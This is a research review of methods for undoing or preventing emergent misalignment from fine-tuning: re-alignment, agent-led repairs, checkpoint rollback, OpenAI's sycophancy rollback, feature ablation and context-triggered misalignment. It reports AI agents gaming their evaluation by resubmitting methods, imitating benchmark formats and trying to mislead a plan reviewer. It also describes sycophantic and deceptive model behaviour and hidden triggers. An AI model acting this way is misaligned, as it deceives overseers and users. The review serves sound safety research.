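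Other evidence suggests that a repaired model may be easier to misalign a second time. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an effect called rehearsal priming, in which a model learns faster from a kind of data it has already trained on, even if later training reversed the first lesson. The experiments had three stages:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a model on one kind of data.
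2. They trained it on the opposite kind.
3. They returned to the first kind and measured how quickly the model changed.

The model changed faster in the third stage when the first stage had lasted longer. This happened both with data that causes emergent misalignment and with positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to be a general property of fine-tuning rather than one specific to harmful behaviour.

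A repaired model can pass the same tests it passed before the harmful training and still differ from the original in its weights. If a customer later fine-tunes it on similar harmful data, the broad misbehaviour could return quickly. A single test straight after the repair would not reveal this. A developer could check by training copies of the repaired and original models on a little harmful data and comparing how fast each becomes misaligned.

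### Automated searches for better repairs

In all these experiments, people chose the corrective data. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for both the data and the training method. The work, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, covers ten failures, including deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and reward hacking.

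For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods and shared their results. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one high-end GPU to improve a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. The agents could not use answers written by a larger model, so they mostly built training data from the small model's own output.

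A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks, whose questions the agents never saw. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these values. If a method closes 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another, the ordinary average is 26%, but the geometric mean is 10%. If it closes none of the gap on even one benchmark, its overall score is zero. This scoring favors broad improvements over ones that work on a single test. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

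The best methods reduced all ten failures and improved results on another benchmark that the agents had not known about. The improvements mostly persisted in Petri, an auditing tool that has another model try to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. A developer who keeps adjusting a repair until the model scores well on one standard misalignment test could have the same problem.

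Mitigation can also be partial. In experiments that tested which parts of the set-up mattered, the full set-up closed only 23% to 29% of the gap for sycophancy.

The agents' methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. This took the agents 6.4 hours on average. The contest was uneven, because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but never saw how it performed, while the agents learned from each attempt. The agents' winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score. The researchers who ran the contest acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

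The study's main limitation for re-alignment is that the small models were ordinary public releases that nobody had misaligned with harmful fine-tuning. It therefore shows that agents can reduce common faults, but doesn't show that they can undo emergent misalignment.

A smaller experiment was closer to a developer's real situation. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset contained about 2,400 examples. The model trained on it scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. That is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 had used Petri scores to choose the dataset, so the audit was not an independent test.

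A monitor also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of these attempts became a reported method. But imitating a benchmark is a serious problem for automated repair, because it could produce a model that passes the test without behaving better elsewhere.

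The study's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, which is more accurate than the broader title used on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents need a benchmark to improve against, and a developer may not have one for a kind of spillover that nobody expected. Anthropic also notes in its summary that the researchers did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a developer who repairs a model partway through training would have to test it again at the end.

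## Stopping early and returning to an earlier checkpoint

Re-alignment adds new training on top of the harmful training. A developer who saved checkpoints can instead go back to one from before the misalignment appeared, and lose only what the model learned after that point. The procedure has three steps:

1. Save a checkpoint every few steps during fine-tuning.
2. At each checkpoint, measure how much of the intended skill the model has learned and how aligned it is on unrelated prompts.
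3. Keep the last checkpoint that passes both tests.

A developer who runs the tests during training can stop at the first sign of misalignment, which is called early stopping. Testing saved checkpoints after training and returning to an earlier one gives the same model but wastes some compute. An activation monitor could show which checkpoints to test first.

Stopping early or returning to an earlier checkpoint works only if the model learns the skill before it becomes misaligned. If both happen at the same time, no checkpoint will have the skill without the misalignment.

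### Which models became misaligned

Schreiber and Goldstein tested which of the two appears first. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families. For nearly all the open models, they did two training runs on insecure code and two on secure code, with different random seeds. They counted a run as emergently misaligned if the model trained on insecure code scored significantly lower on alignment than the one trained on secure code.

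Two open models met this standard in both runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 had gaps of 3.06 and 4.42 points on the 10-point scale, and Qwen3-235B had gaps of 1.02 and 1.21. Three others met it in only one run: Llama-3.1-70B and the versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-30B without chat training. GPT-4o had a gap of 2.38.

Larger models tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 13 models. The researchers acknowledge that this figure depends heavily on a few very large models, and they had to use an outside estimate for the size of GPT-4o. The correlation was stronger after training on reckless medical advice, at 0.90. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among OpenAI's models. Misaligned answers were nearly absent in weaker models, but made up about 20% of answers from GPT-4o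 and about 50% from the newer GPT-4.1. A developer therefore can't establish that a dataset is safe for a large model by testing it on a small one.

### Finding the last safe checkpoint

To measure skill, Schreiber and Goldstein scored how secure the model's code was on coding tasks held out from training. If C₀ is the score before training, C is the score at a checkpoint and C_final is the score at the end, then

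skill learned = (C₀ − C) / (C₀ − C_final)

If the security score falls from 90 to 20 over the whole run and is 27 at some checkpoint, the model has learned 63/70, or 90%, of the skill by that checkpoint.

They then worked backwards from the end of training to find the latest checkpoint at which the insecure model was not significantly worse than the secure one. The table shows all seven runs that ended in misalignment.

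| Model | Run | Last safe step (of 40) | Skill learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no chat training | 2 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, no chat training | 2 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87.2% |

The average is 93%. In five of the seven runs, the developer could have avoided the measured misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill.

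The first DeepSeek run shows the effect most clearly. Each step used 128 examples, so by step 8 the model had seen about 1,000 of its 5,400. It had learned 93.3% of the skill, and its alignment was still close to that of the secure model. Its alignment fell sharply soon afterwards, and the remaining 4,400 or so examples added less than 7% of the skill but nearly all of the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore describe emergent misalignment as a result of overtraining, although few developers would consider a single pass through the dataset excessive.

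The length of training also matters when a developer uses other safeguards. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which tested a way to stop fine-tuning from strengthening harmful features, reports that misalignment came back when training was prolonged.

The right place to stop is hard to predict. In two runs with the same data and settings, Qwen3-235B was safe until step 24 in one and step 12 in the other. Stopping the second run at step 24 because that had worked in the first would have left a misaligned model, so every run needs its own tests.

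Betley and colleagues are more pessimistic about early stopping. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on secure or insecure code with five random seeds and tested it every 10 steps. The insecure and secure models began to differ in alignment after about 40 steps. Their coding had already diverged by then, but the insecure models' coding skill kept improving after that point. They conclude that the skill and the misalignment are too intertwined for a simple fix such as early stopping.

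The two studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. In both, the skill starts to appear before misalignment does. The studies differ on how much of the skill the model has yet to learn when misalignment begins, which seems to vary by model. Even within Schreiber and Goldstein's table, that share ranges from none to a quarter. Whether losing that much by stopping early is acceptable depends on what the developer needs the skill for.

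### How safe a safe checkpoint is

In these results, a checkpoint counts as "safe" if the test finds no significant difference, but the test may be too noisy to detect a real one. One fully trained model without chat training passed despite a gap of 1.34 points.

Searching backwards makes this problem worse, because the developer stops at the first checkpoint that passes. Suppose the test detects a real gap 80% of the time and the last four checkpoints are all misaligned. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them will pass is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A stricter rule would be to test the checkpoints in order and keep the last one before the first failure. This should make little difference for DeepSeek-V3.1, where the drop was sudden, but it might change the results for models that deteriorated gradually.

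The secure model may also be a poor standard. In a later experiment by Schreiber and Goldstein, 22% of the completions from DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code were misaligned, meaning they scored 3 or lower. A checkpoint that matches this model shows no extra damage from the insecure code, but a developer would be unlikely to want to deploy it. Also comparing each checkpoint with the original model would reveal the problem.

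A checkpoint can also pass one test and fail another. When the analysis was repeated with TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, truthfulness fell in 13 runs, nearly twice as many as showed a drop in alignment. Only five runs showed both problems. Early stopping worked well in 11 of the 13 runs where truthfulness fell, keeping 99% of the skill on average.

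In the other two, truthfulness declined almost from the start. In one of these, the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 without chat training was last safe at step 3, when it had learned 5.9% of the skill, but it passed the alignment test until step 36. A developer who ran only the alignment test would have kept a model with nearly all the skill and damaged truthfulness. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that in such cases the model first learns something general, such as being deceptive, and writes insecure code as one instance of it.

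The researchers also tested whether early stopping prevents misalignment or only hides it. They took early-stopped versions of the two consistently misaligned models and added system prompts meant to bring out bad behaviour, such as an instruction to be evil. The results differed between the two models.

| Model and prompt | Secure code | Stopped early | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, told to be evil | 36% | 45% | 74% |
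| Qwen3-235B, three adversarial prompts | 21% to 27% | 43% to 48% | 52% to 53% |

The early-stopped DeepSeek was only somewhat worse than the secure version, and did better than it when the prompt mentioned secure or insecure code. Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the damage. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B was much closer to the fully trained model, which suggests the misalignment had already formed by the last safe checkpoint but did not show on ordinary prompts. A developer should run the adversarial prompts at each checkpoint as well as ordinary ones, and might have to go back further as a result.

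### Weaker results on medical advice

The 67% success rate for medical data in the abstract of Schreiber and Goldstein's paper refers to truthfulness, not alignment. Seven of the 12 models became less truthful after training on reckless medical advice. One of the seven had no safe checkpoint, and four of the other six (67%) had one that retained at least 90% of the training progress. If the model without a safe checkpoint counts as a failure, the rate falls to 57%.

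Early stopping failed on the alignment test. One of the 12 models again had no safe checkpoint. For the other 11, the last safe checkpoint came after 38.6% of the training progress on average, which the researchers measured here by the fall in loss. It came latest for GPT-OSS-120B, at 72.4%, while for Llama-3.1-70B it came at only 5.4%.

Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a model that invents convincing bad advice to test medical students but must be truthful when grading their answers. They say early stopping achieves this. But the four models that kept their truthfulness and most of their training had all failed the alignment test much earlier in the run. Even allowing for the overlap between the medical data and that test, calling such a model free of side effects is an overstatement.

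Early stopping is least useful when the training data is close to what an alignment test measures, as in the medical case but not the coding one. Training a model to deceive or intimidate a rival would probably be another such case.

### Slower training when there are no checkpoints

Schreiber and Goldstein had no access to GPT-4o's checkpoints, so they first tried to make their own by splitting the dataset and training on one part after another. Small parts had no measurable effect, and large ones skipped over the point at which the model changed.

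Reducing the learning rate to 3% of the default shrank the alignment gap between the insecure and secure versions from 2.38 points to 0.56, a 76.5% reduction. With smaller steps, the model should end training at about the stage that a run at the default rate reaches early on.

This is a good result for a single attempt, but it left nearly a quarter of the gap in place. The researchers estimate that access to checkpoints would have removed 95% to 100% of the gap. They extrapolated this from two open models, and nobody has been able to test it on GPT-4o.

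### Restoring only some of the weights

A full rollback gives up everything the model learned after the checkpoint, including anything useful. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, tried a compromise. They returned a small share of the weights to their original values and kept the rest of the fine-tuned model. Their method works as follows:

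1. Give the original and fine-tuned models the same 256 harmful requests, and average each model's activations in a layer two-thirds of the way through. The researchers call this average the harmful direction.
2. For every weight up to that layer, calculate whether moving it toward its original value would make the two models' harmful directions more similar.
3. Among the weights that pass, copy back the original values of the 0.2% with the largest estimated effect.
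4. Repeat for up to 20 rounds, stopping if performance on the intended task falls by more than 5%.

The second step uses the gradient g, which shows how the difference between the two directions changes as a weight increases. If w is the original value and w′ the fine-tuned one, the weight qualifies when

g(w′ − w) > 0

Suppose fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.3 to 0.5. If g is positive, lowering the weight would reduce the difference, so the weight is a candidate for resetting to 0.3. If g is negative, it stays at 0.5. Resetting 0.2% of the weights per round for 20 rounds changes at most about 4% of them.

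Yang and colleagues tested this on 125 fine-tuned models. They trained five open models with 2 to 13 billion weights on five ordinary tasks, such as writing database queries and summarizing conversations. Each task's dataset had five versions, four of which contained some harmful questions and answers. After fine-tuning, the models gave harmful answers to 33.25% of harmful questions on average. After the partial restoration, the average fell to 1.74%, and performance on the tasks fell by only 2.93%.

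(Confusingly, the researchers use "rollback" for the opposite operation, in which they return some of the restored weights to their fine-tuned values because the task has suffered too much. They needed this for only nine of the 125 models.)

These figures measure compliance with harmful requests, which is a different problem from emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues compared the two and found that models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned, while models trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, GPT-4o refused 98.1% of harmful requests after training on insecure code and 99.0% after training on secure code.

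This is a reason to doubt that the method would transfer without changes. It detects changes in how a model processes harmful requests, but an emergently misaligned model may process them almost normally. A developer could perhaps adapt it by comparing the models along a persona direction on unrelated questions, but Yang and colleagues did not try this. Their harmful examples were also mixed into otherwise useful datasets, and separating the skill from the harm would be harder if the skill itself were harmful.

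### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a deployed update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT sycophantic. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was not emergent misalignment, because the update did not come from a narrow harmful dataset.

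Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though people at the company had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because the evaluation and user results were positive. The company later called this the wrong decision.

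The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports by then that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

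About five days passed between the first release and the end of the rollback. That is fast, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Most of the delay was in noticing the problem rather than fixing it. A saved model is of little help until someone realizes it is needed, and here the tests had wrongly indicated that it wasn't.

### What a rollback needs and what it cannot reach

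OpenAI was unusually well placed to revert. It knew an earlier version was acceptable because people had been using it, and it knew roughly when the problem had started because users noticed the change within days of one update. If a fault builds up over several updates, or starts early in training and only shows later, the developer has to test older checkpoints until it finds a clean one. The older the clean checkpoint is, the more useful training the developer loses by returning to it, and the stronger the commercial reasons for keeping the newer model.

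OpenAI also ran the model on its own computers, so it could replace the model for everyone at once. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a corrected version, but other people will still have copies of the old one and may have fine-tuned them further. Yang and colleagues assume that whoever fine-tuned a public model will have to apply the repair. That works for a company that damaged its copy by accident, but not for someone who prefers the misaligned version.

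Rolling back a misaligned model also does not affect other models that have already learned from it. Developers often train models on text that another model wrote, and this can pass on misalignment even when the text looks harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers misaligned GPT-4.1 with insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911. Training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment. A developer who discovers that a model was misaligned would have to find and test every model trained on its outputs, because reading the data could not rule out a problem.

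## Suppressing the misaligned features directly

A developer can re-align a model or return to an old checkpoint without knowing what changed inside it. But if a few internal features carry the misalignment, as the steering experiments suggest, the developer could act on those features alone. There are three places to do it:

1. In the activations of a finished model. Software deletes a direction each time the model runs, and the weights stay as they are.
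2. In the fine-tuning itself. The training program blocks or penalizes the features, so that the weights do not come to rely on them.
3. In the weights after fine-tuning. The developer edits the numbers that produce the features.

Blocking the features during training has worked best so far. The weight edits have worked worst, but their tests have also been the weakest.

### Deleting a direction from a finished model

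Deleting a direction from the activations is called ablation. If a is the list of activations for a token and d is a direction of length 1, the model continues with

a′ = a − (a · d)d

Ablating the direction removes however much of it a token's activations contain, whether that is 3 units or 0.5. Steering adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of how much is present.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this method in *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment*. They extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. Li and colleagues report that the directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Haseeb and Tahir report that Soligo's team also suppressed misalignment in one fine-tuned model using a direction from another. If that held generally, a developer could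 extract the direction once and use it to suppress misalignment in every later fine-tune of the same model.

Li and colleagues found that directions from different datasets are not generally similar. Soligo's datasets all contained advice, and much of the similarity between their directions seems to come from that shared format. In Qwen2.5-32B, the directions from bad medical advice and from unpopular aesthetic preferences had a cosine similarity of 0.80. When the researchers rewrote the medical advice as programming tasks, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the original one.

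A version of Olmo-3.1-32B became misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from a version trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.28%. It appears that using another model's direction can make misalignment worse, so a developer needs a direction from the model being fixed, which requires first finding examples of its misaligned answers.

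Even using the right direction removes only part of the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt ablated the direction of a Qwen2.5 model trained on openly harmful data, and its misalignment rate fell from 21% to 10%. A narrow test can also hide the misalignment that remains. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers misaligned Llama-3.3-70B with risky financial advice, then steered it toward honesty in two ways. Its score on the MASK honesty benchmark rose from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original model's 56.3%. But 24.2% and 20.8% of its answers were still misaligned, compared with 40.7% before steering and none in the original.

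### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona because doing so lowers the loss. If the training program deletes the persona's direction from the activations at every step, strengthening the persona no longer lowers the loss, and the model has to learn the task some other way. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Steering out-of-distribution generalization with concept ablation fine-tuning*. They find the directions with interpretability tools and stop deleting them when they test the model.

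Drake and Eberstadt report that ablating the directions associated with misalignment reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. The ablation is needed only during training, so the developer can deploy the model without it. However, finding the directions requires comparing the original model with one that fine-tuning has already made misaligned.

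The choice between steering and ablation matters a great deal. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate rose from about 24% to about 50% across three training seeds. Steering in random directions did not increase the rate. A plausible explanation is that subtracting a fixed amount pushes the persona below its normal level, so training adjusts the weights to make up the shortfall. Ablation sets the component to zero every time, which leaves no shortfall for training to make up.

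### BLOCK-EM

*BLOCK-EM*, published by Muhammed Ustaomeroglu and Guannan Qu in February 2026, uses a softer constraint. It leaves the features in place but penalizes the model for strengthening them. The two researchers worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers, and an SAE with about 131,000 features at layer 20. They fine-tuned one copy on wrong financial advice until it was misaligned, and used it to choose the features:

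1. They ran both models on the 44 prompts from OpenAI's study and kept the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
2. They steered with each feature in both models, to see whether it could misalign the original and repair the misaligned copy. About 80 features went through to the next step.
3. They varied the steering strength for each of these, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers. Among the features that could both cause and repair misalignment, they kept the 20 that repaired it best.

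They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra term in the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

z is a feature's strength in the model under training, and z₀ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original model given the same text. A feature that rises from 2.0 to 2.5 adds 0.25 to the sum, and one that falls from 2.0 to 1.5 adds nothing. For features that weaken as a model becomes misaligned, the penalty uses z₀ − z instead. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the task loss.

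After one pass through the 5,900 training examples, 40% of the unpenalized model's answers to 29 held-out prompts were misaligned. The rate was 21% with λ at 1,000 and 2.8% with λ at 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of the answers were incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the layers after layer 20, which reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% with hardly any extra incoherence.

Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment in models trained on other harmful datasets. Across six fields, an intermediate penalty cut misalignment by 93% on average and added 2.72 percentage points of incoherent answers. The models still gave the bad advice they had been trained to give, with a relative drop of only 4.14%.

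The reduction depended on which features were penalized. Penalizing 20 random features did nothing, and penalizing the 20 that had changed most achieved only part of it. This agrees with the earlier finding that a feature's change in strength is a poor guide to its effect.

### How the misalignment came back

*BLOCK-EM* reports that misalignment gradually returned when training continued beyond one epoch, even with a heavily weighted penalty. With λ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two epochs. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the 20 features had not recovered, and a developer monitoring only those features would have missed the misalignment.

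Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for why the misalignment returned. The first was that the SAE's features had changed their meaning during training, but the SAE still reconstructed the activations well. The second was that the layers after layer 20, which the penalty does not reach, had learned to produce misalignment by themselves, but the misalignment also returned when the researchers froze those layers. The third, which they did not rule out, was that the earlier layers had learned to carry the misalignment to layer 20 in features outside the chosen set.

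To test this, they used activation patching, which replaces some of one model's activations with another's without changing the weights. They ran the original model and the newly misaligned one on the same text. Each time the misaligned model produced a token, they replaced its layer 20 activations with the original model's, then ran the later layers as usual. The misalignment rate fell from about 32% to zero. None of the answers were incoherent, and 2% were refusals.

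The later layers had kept everything they had learned, so they could not have produced the misalignment alone. In a second experiment, the researchers patched only the prompt tokens, one layer at a time. Patching early layers reduced misalignment more than patching late ones, which also suggests that the process producing it begins before layer 20.

Patching all the activations at layer 20 shows that the signal passes through that layer, but not which features carry it. The researchers therefore repeated their search on the newly misaligned model and found another 20 features that affected misalignment, with about 60% of the steering effect of the first set. Penalizing a combined set of 100 features kept misalignment lower throughout longer training. A developer could keep extending the list this way, but would have to keep testing the model's behaviour to know when the list was long enough.

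### Projecting out a whole persona subspace

In a July 2026 study, Nadaf blocked a small subspace, which is a set of directions taken together. The study used only Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and LoRA, so its results may not carry over to other models or training methods.

Nadaf found the subspace before any harmful training. He ran the model on the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the answer's writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the writer. Nadaf kept four directions at each of three layers.

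Ablating these directions throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0.0%, with no misaligned answers in any of the 83 groups of test prompts. Ablating a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. The original subspace overlaps considerably with a direction for the model's normal assistant character, but the rate was still zero when Nadaf left that overlap out of the ablation. Misalignment had returned in a second epoch with the softer penalty, but Nadaf reports that it did not return with ablation.

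This is the cleanest prevention result so far, but the model also lost the behaviour it was being trained for. Nadaf acknowledges that the ablation may have damaged the model's ability to represent any kind of bad character.

Timing made a large difference. When Nadaf ablated the same directions only after training, while the misaligned model was answering, it removed just 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). The subspace seems necessary for the misalignment to form, but a trained model may have other ways to express it.

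The effect of ablation also depends on where it is applied. Nadaf instead removed the subspace from the gradient, so that updates to certain weights could not point along it. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without this removal.

### Editing the weights afterwards

A weight edit would be the most convenient repair, because it needs no further training and adds nothing to the running model. Nadaf tried three, all based on the same operation:

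W′ = W − U(UᵀW)

W is a weight matrix whose output is added to the activations, and the columns of U are the unwanted directions. After the edit, W can no longer add anything along those directions.

- One edit tried to remove a general disposition toward misalignment while preserving the model's ability to portray a villain. It reduced the second more than the first, although the difference could be chance.
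- Another subtracted the persona directions from the weight changes in three misaligned models. They made up only 0.3% of those changes, and taking them out did not reduce broad misalignment any more than the trained task.
- The last deleted the directions from six tables of weights. Adding the persona back to the activations then produced a preference for misaligned answers just as easily as before.

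Nadaf concludes that such edits leave the disposition in place, but the evidence is narrower than that suggests. Nadaf made only the second edit to models that were already misaligned, and made the other two to the original Qwen. Nadaf also didn't sample answers from the edited models, and measured only the probability they assigned to a set of misaligned answers compared with aligned ones.

The edits may have targeted the wrong directions. Nadaf points out that all three rely on directions found in the activations, which barely overlap with the directions in which fine-tuning changes the weights. The weight changes are concentrated in a small set of directions, and the study did not include editing that set after training.

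Choosing weights by another method has worked better, at least for prevention. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identified weights linked to harmful behaviour in one field and pruned them before fine-tuning. This substantially reduced emergent misalignment in all three fields tested, and pruning weights identified in one field often helped in another. These results do not show that pruning would repair a model that is already misaligned.

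### Telling suppression from removal

An intervention suppresses misalignment if the bad answers stop but the mechanism behind them still works. It removes misalignment if the mechanism is gone. A behavioural test cannot tell these apart, because both kinds of model pass it. Nadaf proposes measuring how hard it is to bring the behaviour back:

1. Add the persona direction to the activations of the edited and unedited models, in increasing doses.
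2. Record the dose at which each model's preference for misaligned answers clearly rises, and how steeply it rises.
3. Extract the persona direction again from the edited model and repeat the test, in case the edit only moved it.
4. Repeat with a random direction, to check that the model is not reacting to any disturbance at all.

If the edit removed the mechanism, the edited model should need a larger dose and respond less steeply. After Nadaf's third edit, the edited and unedited models both reacted at a dose of 0.15, and the edited one responded about 21% more steeply. About 97% of the newly extracted direction lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear. A random direction had no such effect. By this test, the edit at best suppressed the mechanism without removing it. The study's main text and appendix are inconsistent on whether a prompt alone could also push the edited model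 past the threshold.

The test is useful, but this edit was almost certain to fail it. The edit stops six tables from writing the persona into the activations, but the test adds it there directly. Nadaf didn't change the later layers, so they respond to the persona as before.

The comparison is also stricter than most developers need. Nadaf's unedited model was the original Qwen, so an edited model could pass only by being harder to misalign than a normal one. A developer checking a repair only needs to test whether the repaired model is as hard to misalign as the original. If it turns misaligned at a smaller dose, some of the damage remains.

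## Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts

A fine-tuned model can behave well on every standard test question and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its harmful training data. Researchers call this conditional misalignment, and they call the cue that brings it out a trigger. The misbehaviour is as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment. For example, a model with a programming trigger may endorse extreme views or give dangerous medical advice in any conversation that looks like a coding task.

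In *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), Jan Dubiński and colleagues point out that in the original experiment, GPT-4o's misalignment rate rose from 20% to 65% when the questions resembled its coding data. They tested whether three common remedies also remove misalignment in such contexts: training on benign data afterwards, mixing benign data with the harmful data, and rewording the training prompts so that the harmful behaviour looks acceptable. All three greatly reduced misalignment on the standard questions, but some misalignment still appeared after each of them when a trigger was present.

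One proposed explanation for context-dependent misalignment is that fine-tuning can lower the loss either by changing the model's behavior everywhere or by changing it only when the prompt has certain features, such as a code template. Suppose a dataset contains both insecure code and harmless chat. Turning malicious everywhere would make the model better at predicting the code but worse at predicting the chat. Turning malicious only around code would improve its predictions of the code without harming those of the chat, so the harmless examples train the model to behave well outside code contexts.

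If the benign training comes after the harmful fine-tuning, no harmful data remains to reinforce the bad behaviour. But ordinary chat data contains few examples of good behaviour around code, so some of the bad behaviour may persist in that context.

### Benign chat after insecure code

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of harmless chat. They trained three models for each condition and sampled 100 answers to each of the eight original questions. They asked the questions both on their own and with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

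After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions and did about as well as the original model on TruthfulQA. But with the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same prompt. In one of the repaired models, the misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions.

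Each rate is based on 2,400 answers, 800 from each of three models, so 0.41% is about ten bad answers, and the rate without the coding prompt is about one. With so few bad answers, the true ratio between the rates could be well above or below ten. The pattern is better established than the ratio, because it recurred in GPT-4.1, with a second benign dataset, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 even after about 43,000 chat examples. Other programming cues also raised the rate, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

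Both benign datasets consisted of general chat and instructions. Wang and colleagues had re-aligned one of their models with secure code, which corrects the model in the same setting where Dubiński's team found the remaining misalignment. That approach might leave less misalignment, but Dubiński's team did not try it.

### Mixing harmful and benign data

A developer can also add benign examples to the harmful dataset. Wang and colleagues' experiments suggested that this works, since their models scored 0% for misalignment when only 5% of the training examples were bad. Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared several defences for use during training, and Dubiński and colleagues report that mixing in general instruction examples was the most effective. Kaczér's team chose examples that an aligned model would be likely to write and a misaligned one would not.

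Dubiński's team mixed insecure code with harmless chat in different proportions and repeated the tests with and without the coding prompt.

| Share of insecure code and type of test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any share up to 90%, plain questions | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| 20%, coding prompt | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90%, coding prompt | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Making one training example in ten a chat example hid nearly all the misalignment on the plain questions. With the coding prompt, GPT-4o was about as misaligned when trained on 20% insecure code as on 90%, and it was still somewhat misaligned at 5%. Harmful examples that enter a real training set by accident would be diluted in much the same way, so finding no misalignment on the standard questions is weak evidence that they did no damage.

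The averages also hide differences between questions. On one question, in which the user offers the model a wish, GPT-4o's misalignment rate sometimes fell as the share of insecure code rose. A developer therefore can't assume that removing part of the harmful data will make the model safer on every question.

A trigger can be something ordinary users type. After training on a mixture of chat and bad security advice, DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved well on plain questions but misbehaved more often when the questions included a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner.

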